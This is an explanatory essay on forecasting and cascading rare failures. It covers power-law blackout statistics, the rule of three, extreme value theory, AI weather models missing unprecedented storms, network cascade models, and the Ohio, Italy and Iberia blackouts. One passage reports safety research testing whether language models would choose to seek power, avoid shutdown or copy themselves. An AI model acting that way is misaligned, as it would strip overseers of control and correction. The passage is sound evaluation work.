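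This is a good objection to treating the grid literally as a sandpile, but a weaker one to the idea that grids drift toward their limits, because electricity demand varies with the weather and blackouts would cluster in summer anyway. Simulations don't settle the matter. *Evolving Powergrids in Self-Organized Criticality* (2016) describes a model grid of 900 nodes that organizes itself in this way, but its blackout sizes have a tail exponent of only about 0.54. Blackouts ten times larger are therefore only about 3.5 times rarer, a much heavier tail than the American records suggest.

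The rival explanation is highly optimized tolerance. Carlson and Doyle proposed it in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* for systems that designers or natural selection have adapted to known hazards. Their toy model was a forest that managers divide with expensive fire roads. Suppose the forest has two halves of 100 hectares each, and lightning starts 100 fires a century in the eastern half and one in the western half. A fire burns the whole plot where it starts, and the managers can afford enough roads to make 11 plots in total. The least damaging plan is to divide the eastern half into ten plots and leave the western half as one. The forest then loses 1,100 hectares a century, in 100 fires of 10 hectares and one of 100.

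The large fire in this example results from a sensible decision. If the managers made six plots in the east and five in the west, no fire would burn more than 20 hectares, but the total loss would rise to almost 1,700. The best plan is also fragile, because if the climate changed and lightning moved to the west, the forest would lose about 10,000 hectares a century. Carlson and Doyle consider it characteristic of such systems to be robust against expected hazards but extremely sensitive to unexpected ones.

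*Re-inventing Willis* objects that Carlson and Doyle obtain a power law for the sizes of failures only by assuming other power laws. The same objection would apply to my forest example if I had used it to explain a power law, since I simply assumed the difference in lightning between east and west. According to *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013), highly optimized tolerance can produce either a power law or another heavy-tailed distribution, depending on what the designers optimize. The theory can therefore fit the blackout records, but it is also hard to refute.

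Blackout sizes alone can't show which explanation is right, because both predict heavy tails. Cascading alone may also be enough to explain them, since simple branching-process models, in which each failure causes a random number of others, can produce power laws. The two explanations suggest different precautions. If a grid organizes itself toward its limit, its owners need to preserve spare capacity as demand grows. If its designers have optimized it against familiar hazards, they should look for the places they left unprotected because trouble there seemed unlikely.

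### Events too large for the power law

Some extremes may be more frequent or larger than even a power law predicts. These "dragon kings", mentioned earlier, arise differently from the smaller events in the same system. *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (Sornette, 2009) reports them in six kinds of data, including city sizes, earthquake energies and the largest falls in financial markets. A power-law forecast would underestimate such events even if its exponent were right for all the others.

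A model in *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model* suggests how this could happen in a grid. The distribution of blackout sizes in the model can have two peaks, one at small sizes and one at large sizes. The peak at large sizes disappears when the network is small and so sparsely connected that it is close to splitting into disconnected parts. The sizes then roughly follow a power law up to a cutoff. The three servers at 70 units each are an extreme case of the two-peak pattern, because any failure either stays inside one machine or brings down all three.

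The evidence from real systems is harder to assess. *Black swans or dragon kings?* (2011) applies a simple test to natural disasters, financial crashes and electricity price spikes, and concludes that outliers to power-law tails exist. Sornette and Ouillon (2012), in *Dragon-kings*, see clear evidence of such outliers in many systems, but acknowledge that scarce data makes the field difficult. A few unusually large events could mean that a separate mechanism produced them, or that the curve fitted to the other events is wrong.

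Sornette also thinks dragon kings are more predictable than other extremes. *Black swans or dragon kings?* calls this controversial, but notes that forecasters can partly predict the timing of electricity price spikes if they know how much spare generating capacity the market will have. In most markets, they have only limited access to that information. Similarly, the owner of the three servers could predict a collapse only by calculating the margin.

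### A record without failures

When a failure has never happened, there are no past sizes to extrapolate from, but the number of trials without a failure still limits how likely it can be. Suppose the failure has the same probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is a 95 percent upper bound on the probability of failure, which statisticians call the rule of three.

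After 300 trials without a failure, for example, the upper bound on the probability of failure per trial is 1 percent. If the true probability were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials would be less than 5 percent. The true probability may be far lower than the bound, or even zero, so the bound should not be read as a best guess.

Deciding what counts as an independent trial is the difficult part. If a company operates 1,000 automated vehicles for a year and no wheel comes off, it has 365,000 vehicle-days of evidence, and the upper bound on the chance of losing a wheel is about 8 in a million per vehicle per day. This bound is reasonable if wheels come off for unrelated reasons.

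Now suppose the company is worried that a shared computer system could fail and stop every vehicle at once. The vehicles are no longer separate trials, because each day either all of them stop or none do. The company has only 365 fleet-days of evidence, so the bound is 3/365, or about 0.8 percent a day. This is a thousand times weaker than the bound for wheels, and it is compatible with three fleet-wide stops a year. Groups of robotaxis have already stopped together on real roads.

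Buying another 1,000 vehicles would halve the bound on wheel failures that a year of operation provides, but it would not lower the bound on fleet-wide stops. To bring that bound below 1 in 10,000 a day, the company would need 30,000 days without a stop, or about 82 years. It could collect evidence faster by running several fleets, but only if each had its own software and control center. Four such fleets would provide 1,460 fleet-days a year, and a year without a stop would give a bound of about 0.2 percent a day for each fleet.

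Even 365 trials may overstate the evidence. If the company replaces its software every month, most of the year's data comes from software no longer in use. Thirty days without a failure since the last update put an upper bound of about 10 percent on the daily chance of failure. Days when the mobile network worked normally also provide very little evidence about what the vehicles do when it fails.

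A worse mistake is to multiply the vehicles' separate chances of stopping, as if the stops were independent. If each vehicle had an 8 in a million chance of stopping on a given day, the product would be a decimal with more than 5,000 zeros before the first nonzero digit.

### Learning from near misses

The rule of three uses only the fact that nothing happened, but near misses provide more information. If one river came within a few centimeters of the top of its levee five times last year and another never rose halfway up its own, the first is more dangerous, even though neither flooded.

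Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that lets analysts estimate extremes from the highest observations without describing all the ordinary ones. This works because, under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a large sample follow one of three types of distribution. The Gumbel type applies when the tail falls off roughly exponentially or like a bell curve, the Fréchet type applies to power laws, and the Weibull type applies to many quantities with a fixed upper limit.

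The choice of type still matters, because types that fit the same observations can give very different estimates of extremes. Suppose a river's highest level is typically 50 centimeters above normal over 100 days and 100 centimeters over 1,000 days. Under the Gumbel type, each tenfold increase in time adds the same amount, so the highest level over 100,000 days would be about 200 centimeters. Under a power law, each tenfold increase multiplies the level by the same factor, so it would be about 400 centimeters. A 3-meter levee would be high enough only under the Gumbel type.

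Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to AI language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Developers test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries before release, but users may send it billions. Even if the test queries were representative and independent, 1,000 harmless answers would only put the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers at 0.3 percent, or 3 million per billion queries.

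Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, looked for near misses among queries that had received harmless answers. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a query it refuses almost every time may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability and measure it either by sampling many answers or by directly calculating the probability of a particular harmful answer.

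They then forecast the highest elicitation probability in a larger set of queries. They convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and fit a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of how rare each score is. The straight-line fit assumes a Gumbel tail.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has a one in a million (1 in 10^6) chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 (1 in 10^4) chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and extending the line assumes that it will fall by a third again with each tenfold increase in queries. The worst query in 10,000 would then have about a 1 in 460 chance, and the worst in 100,000 about a 1 in 60 chance. A harmful answer that testers would almost never see would therefore be easy to find after release, when there are far more queries.

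To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the actual worst query in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. They were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a log-normal curve fitted to all the queries. A low forecast is more dangerous than a high one because it gives developers false confidence.

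The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 percent, the remaining forecasts must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The method did better at predicting what fraction of queries would exceed a given elicitation probability, with an average error of about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3 to 4 for the log-normal.

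Jones and colleagues also tested whether a model given different instructions about its role would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 in the cases developers most need to forecast, where no instructions in the smaller sample had made the bad choice more likely than not. These were multiple-choice questions, and a model that picks a bad answer on a test might behave differently when it can act.

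The largest forecasts covered sets about a thousand times the size of the sample, still far short of billions of queries. The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers did. This may be reasonable for ordinary use, but an attacker who studies the model will adapt the queries to what works. The forecast is therefore more useful for estimating how often a known kind of failure will occur at scale than for discovering a new kind.

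### Storms stronger than any in the data

Weather forecasting is a more direct test of whether a system trained on ordinary events can predict extreme ones. Conventional forecasts simulate the atmosphere using equations from physics. AI weather models instead learn from past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. They are much faster and often more accurate on average, but they have few examples of the most destructive storms to learn from.

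In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created artificial gray swans by leaving strong storms out of the training data for FourCastNet, an AI weather model. They started with a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2015 and removed every sample in which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed nearly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above. For comparison, they made a second set by removing the same number of samples at random while keeping the strong storms. A third set omitted strong storms only in the Western Pacific, and a fourth only in the North Atlantic. The full data served as a fifth set, and they trained five models on each.

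Sun and colleagues then tested the models on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. Models trained on strong storms forecast the cyclones' growth fairly well, though they tended to underestimate it. Models trained without them did much worse. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, nearly all the first group's forecasts reached Category 5, while the second group's stopped at about Category 3. When given a starting storm already stronger than any in their training data, the models in the second group predicted that it would weaken.

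This failure did not show up in standard accuracy scores. All the models were about equally good at forecasting global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong ones. Models that lost training samples at random still performed well, so losing a quarter of the data does not explain the failure.

The models trained without strong storms in one ocean still forecast Category 5 cyclones there with some success, because they could learn from strong storms in other oceans, but they did less well than the models with full data. Storms outside the tropics did not help, even though some had equally low pressure, probably because different physical processes drive them. A model may therefore be able to forecast an event that is new to a region if its training data include events elsewhere that work in a similar way. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines Dubai's unprecedented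 rainfall in 2024, which the AI model GraphCast predicted well, perhaps for a similar reason.

Sun and colleagues tested only one AI model and one type of extreme weather, partly because training 25 models was expensive. They expected newer models to have the same weakness but had not shown it. Later studies give some support for that expectation. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI models with a leading physics-based one on heat, cold and wind that broke local records in 2018 and 2020. Most of the AI models were better on ordinary days, but the physics-based model predicted the record-breaking events better at nearly all forecast lengths. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the old record.

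The test included more than 160,000 heat records in 2020, but it counted each location and time separately, so one heatwave could produce thousands of records. The total therefore greatly overstates the number of independent events, just as a fleet's vehicle-days overstate the evidence about fleet-wide stops. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in both years and in different climates, so a few heatwaves are unlikely to explain the result.

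They tested models that produce a single forecast. Newer models produce an ensemble, a set of possible forecasts that shows how uncertain the outcome is. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested three such models on 178 cyclones. One of them, FGN, forecast storm locations better than a leading physics-based ensemble for about 90 percent of the 41 storms in the paper's main comparison for 2025. But FGN and another AI model, GenCast, tended to underestimate the strongest winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed closer to the reference data. Better tracking is valuable for evacuations, but it is little evidence that a model can forecast unprecedented strength, because the large-scale winds that steer cyclones are not rare. The paper also did not repeat Sun's test, which removed strong storms from the training data.

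The weakness in forecasting wind strength may be easier to fix than the inability to extrapolate. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model trained on a database of past cyclones as well as general weather data. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of path, strength and size were as accurate as those leading operational models made at least a day later. It can also produce ensembles of up to 1,000 forecasts. If a disaster has a 1 in 500 chance of appearing in each forecast, an ensemble of 50 has about a 10 percent chance of including it, and an ensemble of 1,000 about 86 percent. But more forecasts help only if the model can produce the disaster at all, and good average results over three seasons do not show that it could produce a storm stronger than any it was trained on.

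### Simulating rare events

When a reliable physical model exists, researchers can use it to simulate extremes missing from the record. The simplest method is to run the model repeatedly until one appears, but an event with a one in a million chance per run would take about 10 million runs to produce ten examples. Rare-event sampling reduces the computation by concentrating on the runs that seem to be heading toward the event.

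In one version, researchers divide the path to disaster into stages. Suppose 1 run in 10 reaches the first stage, such as a storm of moderate strength, 1 in 10 of those reaches the second, and so on through six stages. The researchers stop the runs that fall short and start new ones, with small variations, from those that got through. They then multiply the six fractions to get a probability of one in a million. With 1,000 runs per stage, this takes 6,000 runs instead of millions. The method depends on recognizing which runs are moving toward disaster, so it can miss one that develops suddenly from a state that looked harmless.

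Sun and colleagues suggest using fast AI models to predict which runs of a physics-based model are worth continuing. The strong storms from those runs could then be used to train the AI model. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) combines an AI emulator with a climate model in this way. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that Sun still favors linking the two kinds of model, and quotes Hassanzadeh, one of Sun's co-authors, as saying that an AI model trained without any examples of gray swans is unlikely to predict one reliably.

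Another approach is to search for a disaster directly. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They used a weather model to calculate which small changes to the storm's starting conditions would make it behave more like Hurricane Sandy. The altered storm followed a path like Sandy's, with a minimum pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. They found similar possibilities for four other hurricanes.

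The search finds a possible disaster without showing how likely it is. A city could use such a storm to test its evacuation plan, but not to decide how much to spend on a sea wall. *Assessing Catastrophes—Dragon‐Kings, Black, and Gray Swans—for Science‐Policy* quotes Lin and Emanuel, who held that predicting a gray swan is useful only if the prediction includes a probability. That seems too strict for emergency planners, who can learn from a plausible storm without knowing its odds.

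## Overload and dependence: how failure passes from part to part

Preventing large failures depends on knowing how failure spreads from one part to the next, which estimates of their frequency do not show. A part may fail because it has to take over another part's work, as happened to the three servers, or because it loses something the other part supplied, such as electricity or instructions. Both happen in power grids, and grid operators have investigated several large blackouts almost second by second.

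### Work that moves elsewhere

The load balancer divided a failed server's work equally among the others. In most networks the extra work falls unevenly, and some parts receive far more than others. In 2002, Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, proposed a simple model of this. A network consists of nodes, such as power stations or Internet routers, joined by links. Every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of energy or information along the shortest path between them. A node's load is the number of these paths that pass through it, and its capacity is

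capacity = (1 + *a*) × normal load

where *a* is the tolerance. A tolerance of 0.2 means that every node can carry 20 percent more than usual. When a node fails, the paths that ran through it move to the next-shortest routes. Any node whose new load exceeds its capacity fails too, the paths move again, and this continues until no node is overloaded.

Suppose two towns have ten nodes each, one in the center and nine connected only to the center. The shortest route between the two centers runs through node X, and a detour runs through nodes Y and Z. X normally carries 122 paths, 100 between the towns and 22 that begin or end at X. Y carries only 32, because few paths use the detour.

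If X fails, all 100 paths between the towns move to the detour, and the load on Y rises to 131. With a tolerance of 0.2, Y can carry only about 38, so it fails, and Z fails for the same reason. The towns lose contact even though the detour was intact when X failed. Y would have needed a capacity of about four times its normal load to survive. The model gives the least capacity to lightly used backup routes, even though they have to take on the extra load when the main route fails.

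Losing any of the 18 outer nodes would have done no further damage, since it would only have reduced the traffic. Motter and Lai found the same contrast in networks of about 5,000 nodes where a few nodes had many links and most had very few. With a tolerance of 0.2, removing a single heavily loaded node shut down or disconnected more than 3,000 others. Even when every node could carry twice its normal load, the largest connected group shrank by more than 20 percent. Removing a random node rarely did much harm. In networks where every node had exactly three links, no single removal caused a cascade, even with a tolerance of 0.05.

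They also tried the model on a 4,941-node map of the western US power grid. Removing one heavily loaded node left less than half of the grid connected, even with a tolerance of 1. Removing one of the nodes with the most links did not have this effect, so protecting the best-connected substations could miss the dangerous ones.

*Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) applies the model to links instead of nodes and shows that the failure of one link can also overload links far away. According to *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (2025), researchers still have no complete mathematical description of this effect.

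### Counting failures instead of tracing them

Another kind of model leaves out the network's layout and tracks only the number of failures. The engineer Ian Dobson and his colleagues imagined power lines with random loads and the same load limit. Each line that fails adds the same small amount of load to every line still working. *Robustness of Power-law Behavior in Cascading Failure Models* (2016) extends their work.

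Suppose there are 1,000 lines with spare capacities spread evenly between 0 and 100 megawatts. For every megawatt in this range, there are about ten lines with that much to spare. If each failure adds 0.05 megawatts to every other line, it pushes an average of half a line over its limit. Researchers call this average λ (lambda). Each further failure causes another λ failures on average, so the expected total from one failure, including the first, is

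1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1 / (1 − λ)

The total is 2 failures if λ is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9, and 100 if it is 0.99. In the example, a 10 percent increase in the load that each failure adds to the other lines, from 0.09 to 0.099 megawatts, raises λ from 0.9 to 0.99 and makes the average cascade ten times larger.

When λ reaches 1, the formula gives an infinite average. Every cascade in the model still ends, most after a few failures, but the total number of failures follows a power law with a tail exponent of 0.5, so cascades ten times larger are only about three times rarer. Researchers have estimated an exponent of about 1 for American blackouts, which means a lighter tail. The two exponents are not directly comparable, because the model's is based on the number of failed parts and the blackout estimate is based on lost power, but the difference is a reason not to assume that λ is exactly 1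 in real grids.

If λ is above 1, some cascades stop only when the network runs out of parts. In the usual version of the model, where the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, about 18 percent of initial failures start such a cascade when λ is 1.1, and the other 82 percent stay small. An operator would have a 38 percent chance of seeing five initial failures in a row stay small, and could easily conclude that the grid was safe.

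*Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* suggests that utilities may keep λ near 1 because they want to avoid catastrophic blackouts but accept smaller ones to save money. Researchers can estimate λ from records of past outages. However, *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) notes that the model does not directly represent any of the physics. A planner can therefore use it to estimate how strongly failures spread, but not to decide which line to reinforce.

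### North America, August 2003

The blackout of August 14, 2003, developed over an afternoon before its final stage, which took a few minutes. It began around Cleveland, Ohio, where a power station shut down early in the afternoon, so more of the area's electricity had to arrive over long transmission lines. Soon afterward, alarm software failed at FirstEnergy, the local utility, and its operators did not notice.

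Shortly after 3 p.m., a high-voltage line touched a tree and disconnected. Its load moved to other lines, and within 40 minutes two more high-voltage lines had touched trees and disconnected. Smaller lines in the area then overloaded and failed one after another. Shortly after 4 p.m., another major line disconnected, and power began to surge toward Cleveland by longer routes through other states and Canada. The surges caused protective equipment to disconnect lines and power stations across the Northeast.

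Trees can help an overload spread from one power line to the next. Current heats a line, the metal expands, and the line sags, so electricity may jump to a branch below. When the line disconnects, its neighbors carry more current and sag in turn. The *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004), by UCTE, the association of grid operators in continental Europe, explains this process in its account of a blackout in Italy. If the trees underneath have grown too tall, a line can fail this way before it reaches its rated limit.

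The trees were a latent condition in Reason's sense. The alarm failure, by contrast, did harm without overloading anything, because nothing prompted the operators to use the hour or so they had between the loss of the first high-voltage line and the final stage. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003), parts of the United States had no power for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

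### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

On April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their electricity in a cascade that lasted about 90 seconds, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. An expert panel attributed the blackout to fast increases in voltage and cascading disconnections of power stations, in findings published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators. Overloaded lines were not the main problem.

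Too much voltage damages equipment, so generators disconnect automatically when it gets too high. Many generators also help hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which is power that moves back and forth between equipment and lines without doing useful work. Too much reactive power in a region raises the voltage, so when a generator that was absorbing it disconnects, the voltage rises for all the others. The lines may also carry less current after the disconnection, and lightly loaded lines produce more reactive power.

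Suppose the power stations in a region disconnect at 435 kilovolts, 438, 441 and so on. A disturbance raises the voltage to 435 and the first station disconnects. If each disconnection adds 2 kilovolts, the voltage settles at 437 and the cascade ends. If each adds 4 kilovolts, the voltage reaches 439 and the second station disconnects, which raises it to 443 and disconnects the third, and so on until no station is left. In the branching model, λ is below 1 in the first case and above 1 in the second.

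Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that on the morning of the blackout, Spain was exporting up to 5 gigawatts and solar and wind output followed its usual pattern. But the voltage had become more variable from about 9 a.m. Starting at 12:32:57, power stations producing 2.2 gigawatts disconnected in southern Spain within 20 seconds, by an early ENTSO-E count that EPRI (2025), an American research institute, presented that June. Their output equaled about 9 percent of the 25.6 gigawatts of demand that Spain went on to lose. Restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation.

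Rising voltage spread the failure in Spain much as overload had in Ohio in 2003. In Ohio, the remaining lines had to carry more current each time a line disconnected. In Spain, each generator that disconnected raised the voltage for those still running. In both cases, automatic equipment protected individual machines by disconnecting them from a grid that needed them. The remedies differ because cutting off customers relieves an overloaded line but also reduces the current on other lines, which can push a high voltage even higher.

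Some of the disconnections were also hard to see from a control room. World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* says that many inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid, shut down because of high voltage. It adds that small solar installations can face high voltage even when voltage on the main transmission lines is acceptable.

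ENTSO-E called the blackout the first of its kind because it was the first caused by overvoltage, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026). For grid engineers, it was a gray swan rather than a black swan. They knew that high voltage disconnects generators, but no earlier blackout had shown how far the process could go. A 2004 UCTE report listed voltage collapse, but not a runaway increase in voltage, among the main types of instability in power systems. However, the same report had a section on overvoltages elsewhere in Europe after Italy lost its connections, and engineers would not have fitted generators with overvoltage protection if they had never imagined the problem.

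Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that the panel also called the blackout a "perfect storm" of factors. Science Media Centre Spain's *Final blackout report by European operators* lists them as oscillations, poor voltage control, rapid reductions in output, and generator disconnections. Reductions in output affected the voltage, and high voltage disconnected generators. Because the factors were so closely related, multiplying their separate probabilities would have made the blackout look far less likely than it was.

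The panel did not assign blame. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, was represented on it and denied any wrongdoing, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*.

### Two networks that need each other

A grid also depends on other networks. Power stations receive instructions over a communication network, and that network runs on electricity. The branching model shows why such dependence can be dangerous. Suppose each failure in either network causes, on average, 0.6 further failures in its own network and 0.3 in the other. An engineer who studied either network alone would find a λ of 0.6 and an average cascade of 2.5 failures. Across both networks, each failure causes an average of 0.9 others, and the average cascade has 10 failures. If each failure caused 0.5 failures in the other network instead of 0.3, the total would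 be 1.1, and some cascades would never die out by themselves.

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) introduced the best-known model of interdependent networks. The model has two networks with the same number of nodes. Each node is paired with one in the other network, and the two depend on each other. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main group of nodes in its own network.

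The cascade starts when some power stations fail at random. Their partners in the communication network stop working, which cuts other communication nodes off from their main group. The power stations that depend on those nodes then fail too, which cuts more power stations off from the grid. Failures keep passing between the networks until every working node has a working partner in the other network, or no working nodes are left.

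Buldyrev and colleagues calculated how much random damage such a pair can survive. If the links within each network are random and each node has an average of *k* links, a single large network keeps a main group if more than 1/*k* of its nodes survive the initial damage, while an interdependent pair needs more than 2.4554/*k* to survive. With an average of four links per node, removing about 75 percent of the nodes breaks up a single network, but removing about 39 percent is enough to break up a pair.

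The pair also fails more suddenly. As nodes disappear from a single network, its main group shrinks smoothly to nothing. If 61 percent of the nodes survive the initial damage, about 54 percent of the original nodes still work. In the interdependent pair, if 62 percent survive the initial damage, the cascade leaves about 37 percent working. If 60 percent survive, it leaves none. The following figures come from the model's equations for very large networks with four links per node, starting with 60 percent of the nodes:

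| Round | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes still working | 60% | 53% | 43% | 39% | 34% | 30% | 25% | 18% | 11% | 0% |

The losses shrink at first, to only one or two percentage points per round between the fifth and tenth rounds. The cascade would stop if the networks reached a size at which neither damaged the other any further. At the threshold, that size is about 31 percent of the nodes still working, and below the threshold the only such size is zero. The cascade therefore slows down near 31 percent, where an observer might think it was about to stop, and then speeds up again because each network has become so sparse that losing a few more nodes disconnects many others.

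Interdependence also reverses a result about hubs, which are nodes with unusually many links. Hubs help a single network survive random damage, because most random failures hit less important nodes and the hubs hold the rest together. When two networks depend on each other, a hub in one may rely on a poorly connected node in the other. That node is easily cut off, and the hub then stops too. Buldyrev and colleagues found that, for the same average number of links, networks with a few large hubs collapsed after less damage than networks whose links were spread evenly.

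### Italy, September 2003

Buldyrev and colleagues presented the Italian blackout of September 28, 2003, as a real example of their mechanism. Citing a 2008 paper by Vittorio Rosato and others, they wrote that power station shutdowns disabled parts of the communication network, which caused more power stations to fail. UCTE's investigation, however, describes a cascade more like the one in Ohio.

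At 3 a.m., Italy was importing almost 7 gigawatts, about a quarter of the electricity it was using, mostly over lines through the Alps. At 3:01, a Swiss line running at about 86 percent of its capacity touched a tree and disconnected. The operators tried to reconnect it a few minutes later, but a protective device blocked them because the alternating voltages at the line's two ends were too far out of step.

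A second Swiss line took over much of the load and ran at about 110 percent of its capacity. It could do so safely for about 15 minutes, but the operators did not know this. At 3:11, the Swiss control center called its Italian counterpart and asked it to cut imports by 300 megawatts. The Italians had done so by 3:21, but the cut was not enough. At 3:25, the second line sagged into a tree and failed. A third line failed four seconds later, and within about 12 seconds of the second failure, Italy had lost its connections to the rest of the European grid.

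The Italian grid now had far too little power, which made the frequency of its alternating current fall. Automatic equipment cut off some customers and briefly stopped the fall at about 49 hertz, just below the normal 50. Then more power stations disconnected for various reasons, and the system collapsed two and a half minutes after the separation. Berizzi concluded in *The Italian 2003 blackout* (2004) that the automatic procedure could not cut off enough demand to restore the balance. The last customers got their power back more than 18 hours later.

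Before the first line failed, the grid complied with the N-1 rule, which requires it to survive the loss of any single part. The three servers at 60 units each would pass a similar test without intervention, but the Alpine lines passed only because operators were expected to respond in time. Italian pumped-storage plants were using about 3,500 megawatts to pump water uphill, and stopping the pumps would have been the appropriate response. Instead, the Swiss operators requested a reduction less than a tenth that size, ten minutes into the roughly 15 they had to respond. The safety margin depended on a correct decision by a control center with one operator on duty.

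UCTE and the Swiss government disagreed about who was responsible. The Swiss Federal Office of Energy's *SFOE report underscores need for binding electricity trading regulations throughout Europe* argued that the reasons in UCTE's interim report were only the trigger, and complained that the Italians had reacted too slowly to a request the Swiss had made immediately. UCTE's later timeline puts the call about ten minutes after the first line failed, which does not support "immediately". But the Swiss argument about the trigger had merit. A tree started the cascade, but heavy cross-border flows left little time to stop it, and UCTE itself wrote that the grid's designers had not planned for so much trade between countries and that trade had pushed operators closer to the limits.

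The Italian blackout is a useful illustration of Buldyrev and colleagues' model, but weak evidence for it. None of the four main reasons UCTE gives for the blackout involves a failure of the Internet or of a control network that had lost power. Communication equipment may have failed and made the blackout worse, but the overloads, the late response and the shortage of power are enough to explain the collapse. Buldyrev and colleagues' map of Italy does not show whether communication failures contributed, because they drew it by assuming that each Internet server depended on the nearest power station.

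### Where power actually flows

Engineers have a more general objection to these network models, which is that electricity divides among all available routes according to their electrical resistance and related properties. It does not take only the shortest path, as in Motter and Lai's model, or spread only to neighboring nodes. For example, France had contracted to supply Italy with 2,650 megawatts that night, but only 2,212 crossed the French border. Switzerland had contracted to supply 3,068, but 3,610 crossed the Swiss border.

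Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, tested whether this matters for predicting blackouts. They simulated failures and attacks in 40 areas of the eastern US grid and in a standard test network. For each one, they measured how many connections to generators the network lost and how large a blackout followed, using approximate physical laws to model how power redistributes. The correlation between the two measures was 0.48 overall and only 0.21 for random failures. Many failures that cut less than 10 percent of the connections caused very large blackouts.

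Removing the ten nodes that carried the most power caused an average blackout of 72 percent, compared with 20 percent for ten random nodes and 5 percent for the ten that carried the least. This agrees with the warning about heavily loaded nodes from Motter and Lai's simple model. It contradicts an earlier study, also based on a simple network model, which claimed that attacks on lightly loaded nodes could do the most damage.

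In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (2014; journal version 2017), Korkali, Veneman and colleagues joined a 2,383-node model of the Polish grid to a similar communication network. They removed 5 percent of the nodes at random and varied how many grid nodes were connected to the communication network. Under rules like those of Buldyrev and colleagues, every additional connection made the system more fragile.

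They then gave the communication network something useful to do. Once a minute, a control center collected measurements and reduced supply or demand wherever this would relieve overloaded lines. They tried three versions:

- The communication equipment had reliable batteries and kept working when the power failed.
- Communication nodes could fail when their local area lost power. A node in an area that had lost half its power had a 50 percent chance of failing.
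- The failure of a communication node also shut down the generators and customers at the connected point of the grid.

In the first two versions, more connections made large blackouts less likely, and the fully connected system did best. More connections made the system more fragile only in the third version. Korkali and colleagues regard that version as unrealistic, because engineers normally design equipment so that a communication failure does not interrupt the power.

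The Polish figures also suggest that the model of Buldyrev and colleagues is too strict for such a grid. With 2,886 links between 2,383 nodes, the average node has about 2.42 links. A fully interdependent pair of random networks needs an average of at least 2.4554 to function, even before anything fails. Real grids and their control networks function every day. Their links are not random, and a power station can often keep running for a while without instructions.

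The model still applies where dependence is immediate and mutual. If a pumping station stops when the power fails, and the power station stops when its cooling water does, neither can support the other through a failure. In other cases, partial dependence may be best. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) finds that adding some links between two grids reduces large cascades, but adding too many increases them.

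The more physical models also leave things out. Korkali and colleagues assume that voltage stays at its normal level everywhere and that there is no reactive power, and they admit that the second assumption is not particularly good. Their model could not have produced the Iberian blackout, which came from rising voltage and poor control of reactive power. A communication network can stop a cascade only if a person or program uses it in time, and the model's assumptions about people may be too optimistic. Its control center monitors every node it can still reach and chooses the best available response within a minute. In Ohio, control room staff did not notice that they had lost their alarms, and in Switzerland an operator took ten minutes to request less than a tenth of the reduction that was available.

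## Failures that continue after their cause has gone

After the blackouts in Italy and Spain, power stations stood idle until operators restarted them. When a computer service fails, its servers can instead run at full speed while doing almost no useful work, even hours after engineers have repaired the original fault.

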